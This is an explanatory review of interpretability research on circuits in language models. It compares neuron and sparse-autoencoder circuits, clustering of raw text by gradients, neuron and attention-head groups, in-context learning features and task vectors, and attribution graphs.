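Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a direct comparison in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, and they argue that earlier work tested the wrong neurons. An MLP expands its input into a longer hidden vector, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back to the size of the residual stream. Earlier comparisons used entries of this output as neurons, while Arora and colleagues used entries of the hidden vector just before the projection. The nonlinear function acts on each hidden entry separately, which favors storing distinct information in these entries.

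They repeated the four agreement tasks on Llama-3.1 8B, using 300 sentence pairs to find each circuit and 40 to test it. Circuits made of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries. With integrated gradients, SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller than neuron circuits. Switching to relevance patching (RelP) closed the remaining gap, and about 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness.

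RelP takes its gradient from a simplified version of the model that holds the attention weights and other nonlinear factors constant at their values for the current input. Where an MLP multiplies two quantities, RelP also halves the gradient. For example, if h = g·u with g = 2 and u = 3, multiplying each quantity by its gradient gives 2 × 3 for g and 3 × 2 for u. These add up to 12, twice the value of h, so halving the gradients makes the total equal h. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in this experiment.

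Neuron circuits have practical advantages, since they require no SAE training and have no error term. In two Gemma-2 models, hidden neurons again did about as well as SAE features.

Arora and colleagues also ran the tasks without counterfactual sentences, a setting they describe as closer to real-world data, and hidden neurons still gave small and faithful circuits. But the sentences came from the same templates, and the metric was still the difference between the singular and plural verb forms, so much of the contrast remained. They also counted a neuron at two positions as two nodes. The result doesn't show how well neurons would work on biographies, where the search has to pool over positions.

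Pooling might work less well for neurons than for features. A feature's activation is zero or positive, but a neuron can have meaningful values of both signs. One neuron in the agreement circuits is positive on the English pronoun "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. In text with both languages, a pooled score would add together two unrelated functions. The positive and negative sides could have separate nodes, but a person would still have to label both. Arora and colleagues say that their larger circuits already contain too many neurons to read easily.

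Averaging over examples raises another problem for small units. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task by taking the top 10% of units. They measured what share of each circuit consisted of units that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. With EAP-IG, the median share was 88.6% for attention heads and MLPs but 3.9% for hidden neurons. Ten percent is over 20,000 neurons, so many of them may be unimportant and vary by chance, but that share stayed much lower for neurons than for heads and MLPs at every circuit size they tried.

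Circuits made of larger units have the opposite weakness of being less specific to their tasks. When Li and Subramani ablated the heads and MLPs in one task's circuit, accuracy on that task fell by only 0.7 percentage points more than when they ablated another task's circuit. Neuron circuits were much more specific. Their preliminary results suggest that SAE features don't combine the strengths of neurons and larger units. The biography experiment may be a favourable case, because cues to gender such as "she" recur in almost every biography. If each biography depended on different features, an average over the dataset would miss most of them.

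Evidence about neurons on varied text is still limited. Shilov and colleagues looked for groups of up to 128 neurons that are repeatedly important together. They avoided pooling by scoring only the final token of each prompt. One group of six neurons makes the model prefer, after "an", words that start with a vowel. Removing these six substantially changed most predictions. Removing all the other neurons in the same six layers, except four "always on" neurons, left most predictions nearly unchanged.

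Such groups accounted for the contribution of at least one layer in 10.3% of ten million new prompts, and of at least twelve layers in 3.3%. The remaining prompts may depend on larger sets of neurons, or the search may have missed the right groups.

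## Sparse feature circuits for clusters of raw text

For the biography experiment, people chose the task, the labels and the metric. Marks and colleagues also ran their method on raw text without defining a task, and it produced thousands of feature circuits for Pythia-70M. They sorted passages from The Pile, a large collection of varied text, into clusters in which the model seems to predict the next token in a similar way. They then searched for one circuit per cluster.

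### Clustering by gradient similarity

The clustering method comes from *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which suggests that language models learn many separate skills, or "quanta". If each skill depends on its own parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), two predictions that use the same skill should be sensitive to the same parameters.

Each item to cluster is a context x together with the token y that follows it in the text. The loss on an item is −log p(y|x), the negative log probability of that token, and the gradient g of the loss has one entry for each parameter. The similarity of two items depends on the angle between their gradients:

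similarity = 1 − arccos(g₁·g₂ / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)) / π

It is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0.5 if they are perpendicular and 0 if they point in opposite directions. The table shows made-up gradients for a model with four parameters, each named after what it does.

| Context | Next token | Adjectives before "to" | Objects before "to" | Promoting "to" | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They were excited | to | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
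| They asked us | to | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Chapter 3 … Chapter | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The two "to" gradients have a dot product of 4, and each has length √5, so the fraction in the formula is 4/5 and their similarity is about 0.80. Neither shares a nonzero entry with the "Chapter" gradient, so each has a similarity of 0.5 to it. A clustering algorithm would put the two "to" contexts together and leave "Chapter" out.

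Michaud and colleagues sorted 10,000 tokens into 400 clusters. They used only tokens with a loss below 0.1, meaning the model gave the right token a probability above 90%. They also left out tokens that the model could copy from an earlier use of the same phrase, because such tokens are very common and had clustered poorly. Many of the clusters made sense, though not all. In most, the next token was always the same and was usually predicted for a consistent reason, but one cluster contained number sequences that continue with different numbers.

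To check the method, they clustered examples from an artificial task with 500 known subtasks. Examples from the same subtask had more similar gradients on average. But the cluster sizes did not match the known subtask frequencies, so the method makes mistakes even when every example needs exactly one skill.

Ordinary text is probably harder because the method assumes that each prediction depends on one skill, an assumption Michaud and colleagues call "likely unrealistic". When they compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens fell over several increases in size instead of dropping once. If models learn separate skills, this pattern suggests that most predictions use more than one.

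### From clusters to circuits

Besides parameter gradients, Marks and colleagues tried clustering with the activations of model components or SAE features, and with the attribution scores of either. Contexts differ in length, so activations and scores have to be aligned before they can be compared. Marks and colleagues either kept only the last few positions before the predicted token or summed the values over all positions. Parameter gradients don't require this step, because the model uses the same parameters at every position and their gradient already sums the effects over the whole context.

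For most of these vectors, they used spectral clustering, which needs a matrix of the similarities between every pair of items. With 8,192 contexts, that matrix has about 67 million entries. For parameter gradients they used 100,000 contexts, which would have required 10 billion entries, so they switched to k-means, which assigns each item to the nearest of k cluster centres. They first compressed each gradient from millions of entries to 30,000 random sums, which roughly preserve the distances between gradients.

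Each cluster then served as a dataset for the circuit search, which used zero ablation and pooled scores, as in the biography experiment. The metric was the loss, so a score of 0.4 means that removing the feature would raise the loss by an estimated 0.4. That increase would multiply the probability of the right token by e^−0.4, or about 0.67.

Like Michaud and colleagues, they kept only the model's confident predictions, with a loss below 0.1 or 0.3 depending on the experiment. This filter makes a gradient at a single point unreliable. If the right token already has a probability of 0.95, the gradient of the loss with respect to its logit is only −0.05, so even a crucial feature can get a small score. Averaging gradients at ten points between the feature's activation and zero should help, because the probability can fall as the activation approaches zero, which makes the gradient larger.

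### Number sequences and the word "to"

In cluster 382, the model continues number sequences. Early features in its circuit are active on specific tokens such as "3". Later features represent the number more abstractly and are also active on "iii" and "Three". The circuit then combines two kinds of features:

- General succession features, in the attention output of layer 3, promote the next item after many different numbers and letters.
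- Narrow induction features respond to a repeated pattern around one specific number. For example, one is active when "Chapter 3" appears earlier and the text has just reached "Chapter" again, and it carries information forward from the "3".

Together these lead to features in layer 5 that promote one specific successor. The strongest promotes "4" after a list such as "Chapter 1… Chapter 2… Chapter 3… Chapter". Marks and colleagues tried to exclude induction by dropping any context in which the last token and the answer had already appeared side by side. This example passes the filter because "Chapter 4" has not appeared before, although the model still relies on the repeated "Chapter".

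In cluster 475, the next token is "to" before a verb. The circuit begins with features for verbs that often take an infinitive, such as "remember" and "require". It then splits into two routes, one with features active on words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to", and the other with features active on the object of a verb, as in "They asked us to". Both routes affect the output in layer 5 but remain partly separate.

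Each cluster's circuit contains several mechanisms, even though the cluster looks like one behaviour. The invented gradients show how this can happen. "They were excited" and "They asked us" have similar gradients mostly because both use the parameter that promotes "to", even though the model arrives at "to" in different ways. Marks and colleagues do not say which kind of vector produced cluster 475, but clustering by activations or attribution scores could group these contexts for the same reason.

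Mixing mechanisms in a cluster also dilutes scores, just as mixing sentence structures does under a schema. The circuit for cluster 475 includes only nodes with an absolute score above 0.25, so it can miss a mechanism essential to a minority of the cluster.

The average also does not show whether two mechanisms work together. In the "Chapter" example, succession and induction contribute to the same prediction, whereas a sentence like "They were excited to" has no object, so the route that relies on one cannot contribute. A pooled circuit can contain both kinds of features in either case, so one would need the scores for individual contexts to tell whether the mechanisms cooperate or alternate.

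### Evidence for the cluster circuits

Marks and colleagues call evaluating these clusters and circuits an open problem, and their evidence is mostly qualitative. They labelled the features in the two circuits described above and published the other circuits without labels. They report faithfulness scores for subject-verb agreement but not for the clusters.

The best evidence that the pipeline works is that it found succession and induction, although neither was specified in advance. Other researchers had already studied both in attention heads, using prompts they wrote themselves. However, two selected examples reveal little about how many of the thousands of circuits are accurate. A stronger test would be to find each circuit using part of its cluster, ablate everything outside the circuit, and measure the loss on the remaining contexts. Clusters of about 25 contexts provide little data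 for this, so the test would probably require much larger samples of text.

### Groups of neurons that recur across prompts

Shilov and colleagues also start from varied text, but they group neurons instead of contexts. A prompt can therefore involve several groups, which suits predictions that depend on more than one skill. For each of ten million prompts, they recorded the five highest-scoring MLP neurons in each of the first 30 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, for a total of 150 per prompt. Half of the prompts came from educational web pages, and the rest from Wikipedia and mathematical text. About 500,000 extra prompts covered code, quiz questions, other languages and famous passages.

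They then built a graph that connects two neurons if both rank highly on the same prompts more often than chance would predict. Suppose two neurons each rank highly on 1% of ten million prompts. By chance, both would rank highly on about 1,000 of the same prompts, with a standard deviation of about 32. If both rank highly on 1,500, the excess is nearly 16 standard deviations, and the graph connects them because the threshold is 8. Shilov and colleagues used the Leiden algorithm to divide this graph into densely connected groups, called communities. They ran it at six levels of detail and combined the results.

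To test a group on a new prompt, they ablated neurons at the final position and measured the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is 0 if they are identical. The results below are for the six neurons that favour words starting with a vowel after "an", tested on 8,000 randomly chosen prompts ending in "an".

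| Neurons set to zero in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Required to pass |
|---|---|---|
| The six neurons | 4.99 | at least 0.7 |
| All except the four "always on" neurons | 3.15 | at least 0.7 |
| All except the six and the four "always on" neurons | 0.053 | at most 0.2 |

The condition in the middle row excludes predictions that the layers hardly affect, because almost any small set of neurons would appear sufficient to preserve them.

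The method found thousands of groups. The examples below show the model's top prediction before and after ablation.

| Function | Neurons | End of the prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there | are | is |
| Copy a name from the context | 7 | should check the (after a mention of "Delta.exe") | Delta | location |
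| Multiply | 42 | Prime factorization: 799 = 17 x | 47 | 43 |
| Choose the ending of an ordinal | 21 | Last updated date: 22 | nd | th |

Most groups have simpler functions. Shilov and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra, a language model, classify 5,281 groups that passed on at least ten new prompts. It labelled 42.3% as completing common phrases such as "each other" and 19.5% as raising or lowering the probability of a particular word across unrelated contexts. Only 2.9% concerned grammar, but these covered 15.3% of the prompts that any of the classified groups explained. Shilov and colleagues warn that some labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

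The groups' 10.3% coverage of new prompts should also be compared with a baseline. In a smaller run with one million discovery prompts, the groups covered 9.94%, compared with 2.91% when Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between groups within each layer. Some shuffled groups may pass because they contain one very influential neuron. In the group that copies names, for example, removing a single neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

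Other groups are more redundant. Removing any one of the six "an" neurons changed almost nothing, and one pair of them preserved the prediction nearly as well as all six. So someone who ablated the neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them matters.

These groups have no edges showing how information flows, so they are not circuits. The connections in the graph are undirected and record only that two neurons tend to be important together. Because the method looks only at the final position, it cannot find a neuron that detects the "2" in "2+5=" before a later neuron does the addition. It also leaves out attention heads, although the copying group must depend on them to move the name to the final position. Marks and colleagues' cluster circuits do have edges, but the causal evidence for the neuron groups is much stronger.

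### Attention heads that are active together

Shilov and colleagues' test matters because components can form a clear group without supporting the behaviour. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, grouped heads by activity alone and then tested the groups by ablation. For each of 2,000 passages of natural text, Xu chose one position and recorded the largest attention weight each head gave to any token. A head counted as active if this weight was above the head's median. Xu clustered heads that tended to be active together, then ablated one group per model and compared the damage with that from ablating five random sets of the same size.

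The models were OLMo 1B, Pythia 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few of many alternative MLPs, called experts. In OLMoE, clustering over all passages produced groups unrelated to known types of heads. Xu therefore split the passages by which experts processed them and found a more promising group in one of the four subsets.

| Model and passages | Heads ablated | Change in loss | Change with random heads | Change in accuracy |
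|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | −17.4 points |
| Pythia 1B | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −6.8 points |
| OLMoE, subset used to find the group | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | −1.7 points |
| OLMoE, other passages | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 | +1.2 points |

The groups in OLMo and Pythia passed. In OLMoE, removing the group lowered the loss, so its heads made predictions worse on average, even though the group matched known head types better than groups from random splits of the passages did. The failure is less clear than the loss suggests, because removing the group also lowered the logit of the right token in the subset used to find the group, which counts as damage under Xu's criteria.

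The two successes also have limits. Xu used existing labels for the heads to choose the number of clusters and the group to test, so the search was not fully unsupervised. Also, the random heads in Xu's protocol can come from any layer, whereas all ten heads in the OLMo group are in the first two layers. Early heads may be more important in general, so random sets from those layers would have been a fairer comparison.

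Xu also clustered heads on artificial prompts built around repeated sequences. In any given model, the resulting groups barely matched the groups from natural text, with an agreement score of at most 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Some of the mismatch may be noise in the clustering, but the result suggests that artificial prompts are a poor way to learn which heads are active together in ordinary text.

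Shilov and colleagues have separate evidence that activation is a weak basis for finding groups. When they ranked neurons by activation alone, without gradients, the resulting groups covered 2.5–2.7% of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled groups.

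## In-context learning: sparse features grouped by kind of token

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Researchers usually study it with few-shot prompts, which give several examples and then a new input:

> Follow the pattern:
> hot → cold
> big → small
> fast →

The model should continue with "slow". Few-shot prompts are less regular than a template, because the inputs and outputs differ in token length and the number of examples can vary, but the same kinds of token (inputs, arrows, outputs) recur, which makes these prompts more regular than a biography or a web page. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, used this regularity to adapt the method that Marks and colleagues had applied to biographies. The adapted method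 adds up a feature's scores within each kind of token instead of over the whole prompt.

They looked for circuits in Gemma-1 2B, an 18-layer model with about 30 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. Their 23 tasks included antonyms, translation, verb forms, national capitals and the professions of well-known people.

### Six kinds of token

| Kind | Tokens it covers | In the example |
|---|---|---|
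| Prompt | The opening instruction | Follow the pattern: |
| Input | The last token before each arrow | hot, big, fast |
| Arrow | Each arrow | → |
| Output | The last token before each line break | cold, small |
| Newline | Each line break | |
| Extra | Everything else | "un", if "unhappy" splits into "un" and "happy" |

Each pair of a feature and a kind is a separate node. For feature i and kind k, the score is

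score(i, k) = (1/|D|) · Σ_x Σ_{t of kind k in x} (score of feature i at position t in prompt x)

Suppose a feature's scores add up to 0.5 at the arrows and −0.4 at the outputs. Summing over all positions would give 0.1, and the search might drop the feature. Grouping by kind of token splits it into two nodes, one for each score. The circuit can also have edges from outputs to arrows, which represent information moving from finished examples to the places where the model predicts the next answer.

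A kind of token can recur any number of times in a prompt, but each span in a dataset schema occurs once and in a fixed order. A schema for few-shot prompts would therefore need separate spans for the first example, the second example and so on.

### Scoring without counterfactual prompts

The metric is the log probability of the right output for every example except the first, which the model must predict before seeing the task. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that a metric based only on the final output often gave task-related features strongly negative scores at the other examples. They suspect that gradients fade before reaching earlier examples, or that mechanisms for copying repeated text matter more for the last output. Counting more outputs gives more weight to the features that solve the task relative to those that copy.

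Under this metric, a feature's total for "output" depends more on the early examples. In a prompt with five completed examples, the first output can influence four later predictions, the fourth only one, and the fifth none.

As in the biography experiment, the scores estimate the effect of zero ablation. Marks and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten points, but Kharlapenko and colleagues multiplied each activation by the gradient at a single point. They compared the resulting estimates with the real effects of zeroing the nodes. The correlation was low before layer 6, and for features of attention and MLP outputs it was adequate only in the last third of the model. Partly for this reason, they searched only layers 10 to 17. Possible causes of the low correlation include the quality of the SAEs, the difficulty of the tasks and the pooling within kinds of token.

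### Task vectors

Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues had earlier and independently found that a single vector, called a task vector, can represent a task demonstrated in the prompt. Averaging the residual stream at the arrows over many antonym prompts gives a task vector for antonyms. Adding it to the residual stream at the arrow of a prompt with no examples, such as "fast →", makes the model more likely to answer "slow". In Gemma-1 2B, task vectors worked best in the middle layers, and Kharlapenko and colleagues chose layer 12.

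Applying an SAE directly to a task vector failed to break it into readable features. More than ten features were active on average, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the reconstructed vector worked noticeably worse than the original. SAEs are trained on single activations, and a task vector, which is an average over many prompts, may not resemble any of those activations.

Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore devised task vector cleaning:

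1. Encode the task vector with the SAE to get a starting weight θ_i for each feature.
2. Build a new vector from the weights, add it at the arrow of 24 zero-shot prompts, and measure the model's loss on the right outputs.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss plus a penalty, and return to step 2 until the number of active features stops changing.

The quantity to minimise is

L(θ) = −log p(right output) + λ · Σ_i |θ_i|

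Suppose λ is 0.02. Removing a feature with a weight of 2 lowers the penalty by 0.04, so the optimiser drops it if that would raise the loss by only 0.01. For a feature with a weight of 4, the penalty falls by 0.08, so the optimiser keeps it if removing it would raise the loss by 1.5.

Cleaning removed 50–80% of the active features in Gemma-1 2B, Phi-3 and two Gemma 2 models while roughly preserving the vectors' effect on the loss. An earlier post from the same project, *Extracting SAE task features for ICL*, reports a larger reduction in Phi-3, from about 100 features to 8–15.

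The procedure is a form of fine-tuning, and the post rates its faithfulness to the original task vector as low. A cleaned vector can outperform the original. On whole-sentence translation from English to Spanish, cleaning a vector from single-word prompts reduced the loss from 18.13 to 14.68. The optimisation uses only zero-shot prompts, so it could find features that induce a task even if the model doesn't use them when it processes examples. Testing whether the model uses them requires few-shot prompts.

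### Execution and detection features

The cleaned vectors contained what Kharlapenko and colleagues call task-execution features. In ordinary text, these are most active just before a task is completed. The antonym feature, for example, is active on "and" in phrases like "hot and cold", before the antonym appears.

The circuit search found a second family, task-detection features, which are active on the token that completes a task. For example, the antonym detector responds to text such as "Upper Zone and 75 Bottles in Lower Zone". The table shows what share of each family's total activation in few-shot prompts falls on each kind of token, averaged over tasks.

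| Kind of token | Execution features | Detection features |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89.8% | 0% |
| Output | 6.5% | 96.8% |
| Input | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Newline | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Prompt | 0% | 0% |

Kharlapenko and colleagues tested whether execution features cause the behaviour by adding them one at a time at the arrow of zero-shot prompts, using 32 word pairs per task. Most features with a strong effect helped only one task or a few related ones. Tasks that translate from English shared a general "English to foreign language" feature. The cleaned vectors for these tasks also contained features active on any foreign text, which may supply the target language.

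The main heatmap makes the features look somewhat more task-specific than they are, because it sets weak effects to zero and omits features with little effect on any task. The unfiltered results still show only a few strong features per task. Subtracting features from few-shot prompts had less task-specific effects, since features unrelated to a task also reduced accuracy on it. Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that steering (adding or subtracting features) may not be enough to explain in-context learning.

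For detection features, they inserted an invented example into the prompt and added the feature at the example's output. This worked best in layers 10 and 11, just before the execution features at layer 12. The earlier post used "X -> Y" as its example. In that post, vectors taken from output tokens usually failed before cleaning but often worked afterwards, which is another reason to think cleaning does more than change the notation.

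The features' names may also be too narrow. According to the post, the feature for turning present-tense verbs into the past is active wherever the text calls for a past-tense verb, even when no present-tense form came before it. A detector for the country-to-capital task is active on capitals in text that never mentions the country.

### An antonym prompt from start to finish

In the example prompt, the search groups "cold" and "small" as outputs and the three arrows as arrows. A feature that is active on both outputs gets a single score, the sum of its effects there. Kharlapenko and colleagues show a part of the antonym circuit with high scores, which has three stages:

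1. Detection feature 11050 is active on output tokens, where a pair of opposites is complete.
2. A single attention feature carries this information to the arrows.
3. Execution features in the MLP output and the residual stream become active at the arrows, and the model predicts an antonym.

These stages explain how the model could identify the task as antonyms, but not how it gets from "fast" to "slow" rather than to some other antonym. The model uses the same execution feature for every input, so information about the word "fast" has to reach the prediction by another route.

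Kharlapenko and colleagues tested the link between the first and last stages using the detection and execution features with the strongest steering effects for each task. They removed the detection feature's direction from the activations, held the attention weights fixed, and measured how far the execution feature's activation fell. It fell substantially for most tasks, and removing one translation task's detection feature also affected the execution features of other translation tasks.

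The links were unusually weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its "-ing" form. The SAEs split some detectors into narrower features, which may explain the weak links in the profession task. The strongest detector for professions responds to journalism, so removing it should make little difference to a prompt about footballers or painters.

The test holds the attention weights fixed, so it measures only what the heads copy, not where they attend. If detection features also attract attention to the outputs, the true connection could be stronger than measured.

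### Size and specificity

Circuits of 500 nodes reached an average faithfulness of 0.6 on prompts that the search had not used. When Kharlapenko and colleagues instead removed the most important nodes, they had to remove several hundred to damage performance severely. A few dozen were enough for the tasks that Marks and colleagues studied. In-context learning seems to depend on more features than those tasks do, or on features with more backups.

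If ablation covers only layers 11 and 12, 10 to 60 nodes are enough for a faithfulness of 0.6. This result is easy to misread because all the other layers keep running and can supply much of the computation. The same is true to a lesser extent of the 500-node circuits, because the search left out the first layers.

The evidence that circuits are specific to their tasks is stronger. For each task, Kharlapenko and colleagues ablated the highest-scoring nodes until faithfulness fell to 0.3, then tested the other tasks. Most were largely unaffected. The exceptions were tasks closely related to the ablated one, such as different translation tasks, or naming a person's language and naming a place's language.

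*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* avoids some of the problems with attribution scores. It places SAEs only at intervals in the residual stream and optimises a binary mask to choose which features to keep. It reports that learning the mask works significantly better than thresholding attribution scores.

### How much the grouping helps

The activation table suggests that grouping by kind of token changes little for the two families. About 90% of an execution feature's activation is on arrows, so a single sum over the prompt would come mostly from arrows anyway. Grouping should matter more for features that are active on several kinds of token, and for the edges, because a single sum would hide the step from outputs to arrows. Kharlapenko and colleagues did not compare their circuits with circuits pooled over the whole prompt, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

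Someone also has to choose the kinds of token. This is easy when arrows and line breaks mark the boundaries, because a short program can label every token without a language model, but ordinary text has no such markers. Even in few-shot prompts, one kind can include tokens with different roles. If "Burkina Faso" is an input and "Buenos Aires" an output, "Burkina" and "Buenos" both count as "extra", so the circuit mixes the start of an input with the start of an output.

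### Keeping the examples apart

Grouping discards the order of the examples. The outputs "cold" and "small" belong to the same node, so a connection from the first output to the second looks the same as one within a single output. How much this matters depends on whether the model processes each example independently.

In some models it may matter little. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes small trained transformers in which one attention head spreads its attention over the whole sequence and averages the resulting information into a task vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) similarly conjectures that task vectors are linear combinations of the preceding examples.

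Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, tested this directly in Gemma-2 models. They gave each example one node for its input, one for its separator and one for its output, however many tokens the input or output contained. This amounts to a schema with numbered spans. To remove a connection between two nodes, they replaced the keys and values it carries with those from a prompt of random words with the same separators and token counts.

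The first circuit kept only the connections that would be enough if the model read each example on its own. These run from each input to its output, from each output to the final separator, and from the new input to the final separator. In Gemma-2 2B, this parallel circuit reached at least 85% of the full model's accuracy on three of five tasks, but less than 60% on the other two, capitalising words and naming capitals. Adding connections between the examples' inputs or between their outputs brought every task to at least 90% with ten examples, and the same circuits did as well in the 9B and 27B versions.

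So later examples draw on earlier ones. The links between outputs carry information about what sort of answer to expect, and sometimes about the task itself. These connections are mostly in the lower half of the model, while the final collection of task information happens in the middle and upper layers. A search that begins at layer 10 of 18 could therefore miss the earlier stage even if it kept the examples apart. The comparison isn't exact, because Bakalova and colleagues studied a newer model. (They describe the circuit by Kharlapenko and colleagues as coming from Gemma-2 2B, but it comes from Gemma-1 2B.)

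The links between examples matter more when the examples are ambiguous. For example, "put → put" could show either the past tense or copying. Bakalova and colleagues made past-tense prompts in which seven of the ten examples were ambiguous in this way.

| Connections kept | Accuracy on ambiguous prompts |
|---|---|
| All (the full model) | 95% |
| Parallel circuit | 56% |
| Parallel circuit and links between neighbouring examples | 68% |
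| Parallel circuit and wider links, including separators | 89.9% |

On ordinary past-tense prompts, the parallel circuit scored 93%. Further tests showed that the three clear examples carried the decisive information, but only if the model had processed them alongside the ambiguous ones. A single "output" node cannot represent this, because it adds the clear and ambiguous examples together.

The same experiments suggest that detecting a task requires different information for different tasks. When Bakalova and colleagues passed information from mismatched pairs such as "France → London" to the final separator, the model failed at the capitals task. A feature that responds to any capital, like the one in the earlier post, could not distinguish these pairs from correct ones. But mismatched pairs preserved over 90% of the accuracy when the task was matching athletes to sports, so for that task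 the model seems to need only the types of input and output.

### Later evidence on the two families

Research on attention heads supports part of the division between detection and execution. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that heads that recognise the task attend more to the examples' outputs, while heads that work out the answer focus on the new input. The recognition heads could link detection features to execution features. The heads that work out the answer may be the missing route by which "fast" influences the prediction.

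In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied SAE features that take part in operations defined by the prompt, such as copying, applying a made-up rule or translating. In Gemma-2 2B, they found between 4 and 78 such features per task, in dictionaries of about 65,000 features. Most belonged to one task, but a few recurred across several. This broadly agrees with the steering results, though Hoang and colleagues selected features differently and did not set out to replicate those results.

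They then removed the same feature in many prompts and compared the changes in the logits. For these features, the changes mostly had no common direction, which is how execution features should behave. Removing an antonym feature should lower the logit for "cold" when the input is "hot" and the logit for "slow" when the input is "fast", and those two changes have little in common. Averaging a feature's effect on each word over many prompts could therefore make an important execution feature look weak. The loss on the right answer, which Kharlapenko and colleagues used, avoids this problem because the right answer changes with the input.

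*Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports a contrasting result from a much simpler setting. It trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. A few SAE features correlated strongly with quantities the task needed, but setting them to zero barely reduced accuracy. The addition was spread across a low-dimensional space rather than located in individual features. These models learned only one kind of task, so they did not need to recognise which task a prompt called for. Even so, the result is a reason to be careful with the word "execution", because the features in Gemma-1 2B may signal to later layers that an antonym is needed while other parts of the model find it.

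## Circuits for one prompt at a time

Most of the methods discussed so far average scores over many prompts before they select a circuit, so they need a rule for matching positions across prompts. The alternative is to find a separate circuit for each prompt and compare the circuits afterwards. Each prompt can then have any length and structure, and every token keeps its exact position in the graph.

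### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which trace how features lead from the words of one prompt to the predicted token. The Anthropic researchers applied the method to a small 18-layer model and to their company's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The features come from a transcoder. An SAE rewrites an activation as a sum of features, whereas a transcoder uses features to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it can stand in for the MLP. In the cross-layer version that Ameisen and colleagues prefer, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The predicted MLP output in layer ℓ is

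ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_{k→ℓ} · a_k

Here a_k contains the activations of the features that read from layer k, and the matrix W_{k→ℓ} converts them into a contribution to layer ℓ.

Cross-layer features make the graphs shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in layer 1. Collapsing features can also hide real steps. In the longer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other from layer to layer, which the shorter graph does not show.

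Substituting the transcoder for every MLP gives a replacement model. On test prompts that the original 18-layer model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, a replacement with 10 million features had the same most likely next token as the original about half the time. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the transcoder's errors back in and hold the attention weights and normalization factors at their original values. This local replacement model reproduces the original model's output exactly, but it may compute that output differently.

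With those quantities fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The edge from feature s to feature t is

edge(s, t) = a_s · w(s, t)

where a_s is the activation of s and w(s, t) is the total weight of the direct paths between them. If two features with activations of 2 and 3 connect to t with weights of 0.5 and −0.2, their edges are 1.0 and −0.6, and together they contribute 0.4. Unlike the scores in attribution patching, these are exact shares, but only for the local replacement model.

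### Pruning and grouping the nodes

Each node is a feature at one position, and the graph also has nodes for token embeddings, errors and logits. About a hundred features are active on each token, so even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune the graph, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into every node so that they sum to 1. If A is the matrix of these scaled edges, the total influence of each node on every other is

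B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The powers of A cover paths of one step, two steps, and so on. If a feature supplies 0.5 of a logit's input and the word "Digital" supplies 0.4 of that feature's input, this path adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the word's influence on the logit. Pruning removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. The default setting typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

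In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the last three words of the name. Features for "Digital" promote features for saying "D" in the right place, and these lead to features for saying "DAG".

Three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the first letter matters for the acronym, so Ameisen and colleagues put all three in one group, called a supernode. They form these groups by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried produced all the groupings they needed. The groups also depend on the prompt. In a sentence about cameras, the meaning of "digital" would matter more than its first letter, and the same features might belong in different supernodes.

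Reading the graphs therefore takes much longer than generating them. When Anthropic released open-source tools for the method, it included graphs it had not yet analysed and invited others to look for interesting circuits in them.

### Testing the graphs

A graph describes the local replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues test it by changing features in the original model. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the sign of the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 but kept the tens digit. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91.

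Across many pairs of features, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the real effect on the second of ablating the first. Making the same changes to the local replacement model and the original model had similar effects one layer later, but the differences grew over subsequent layers, so short paths in a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

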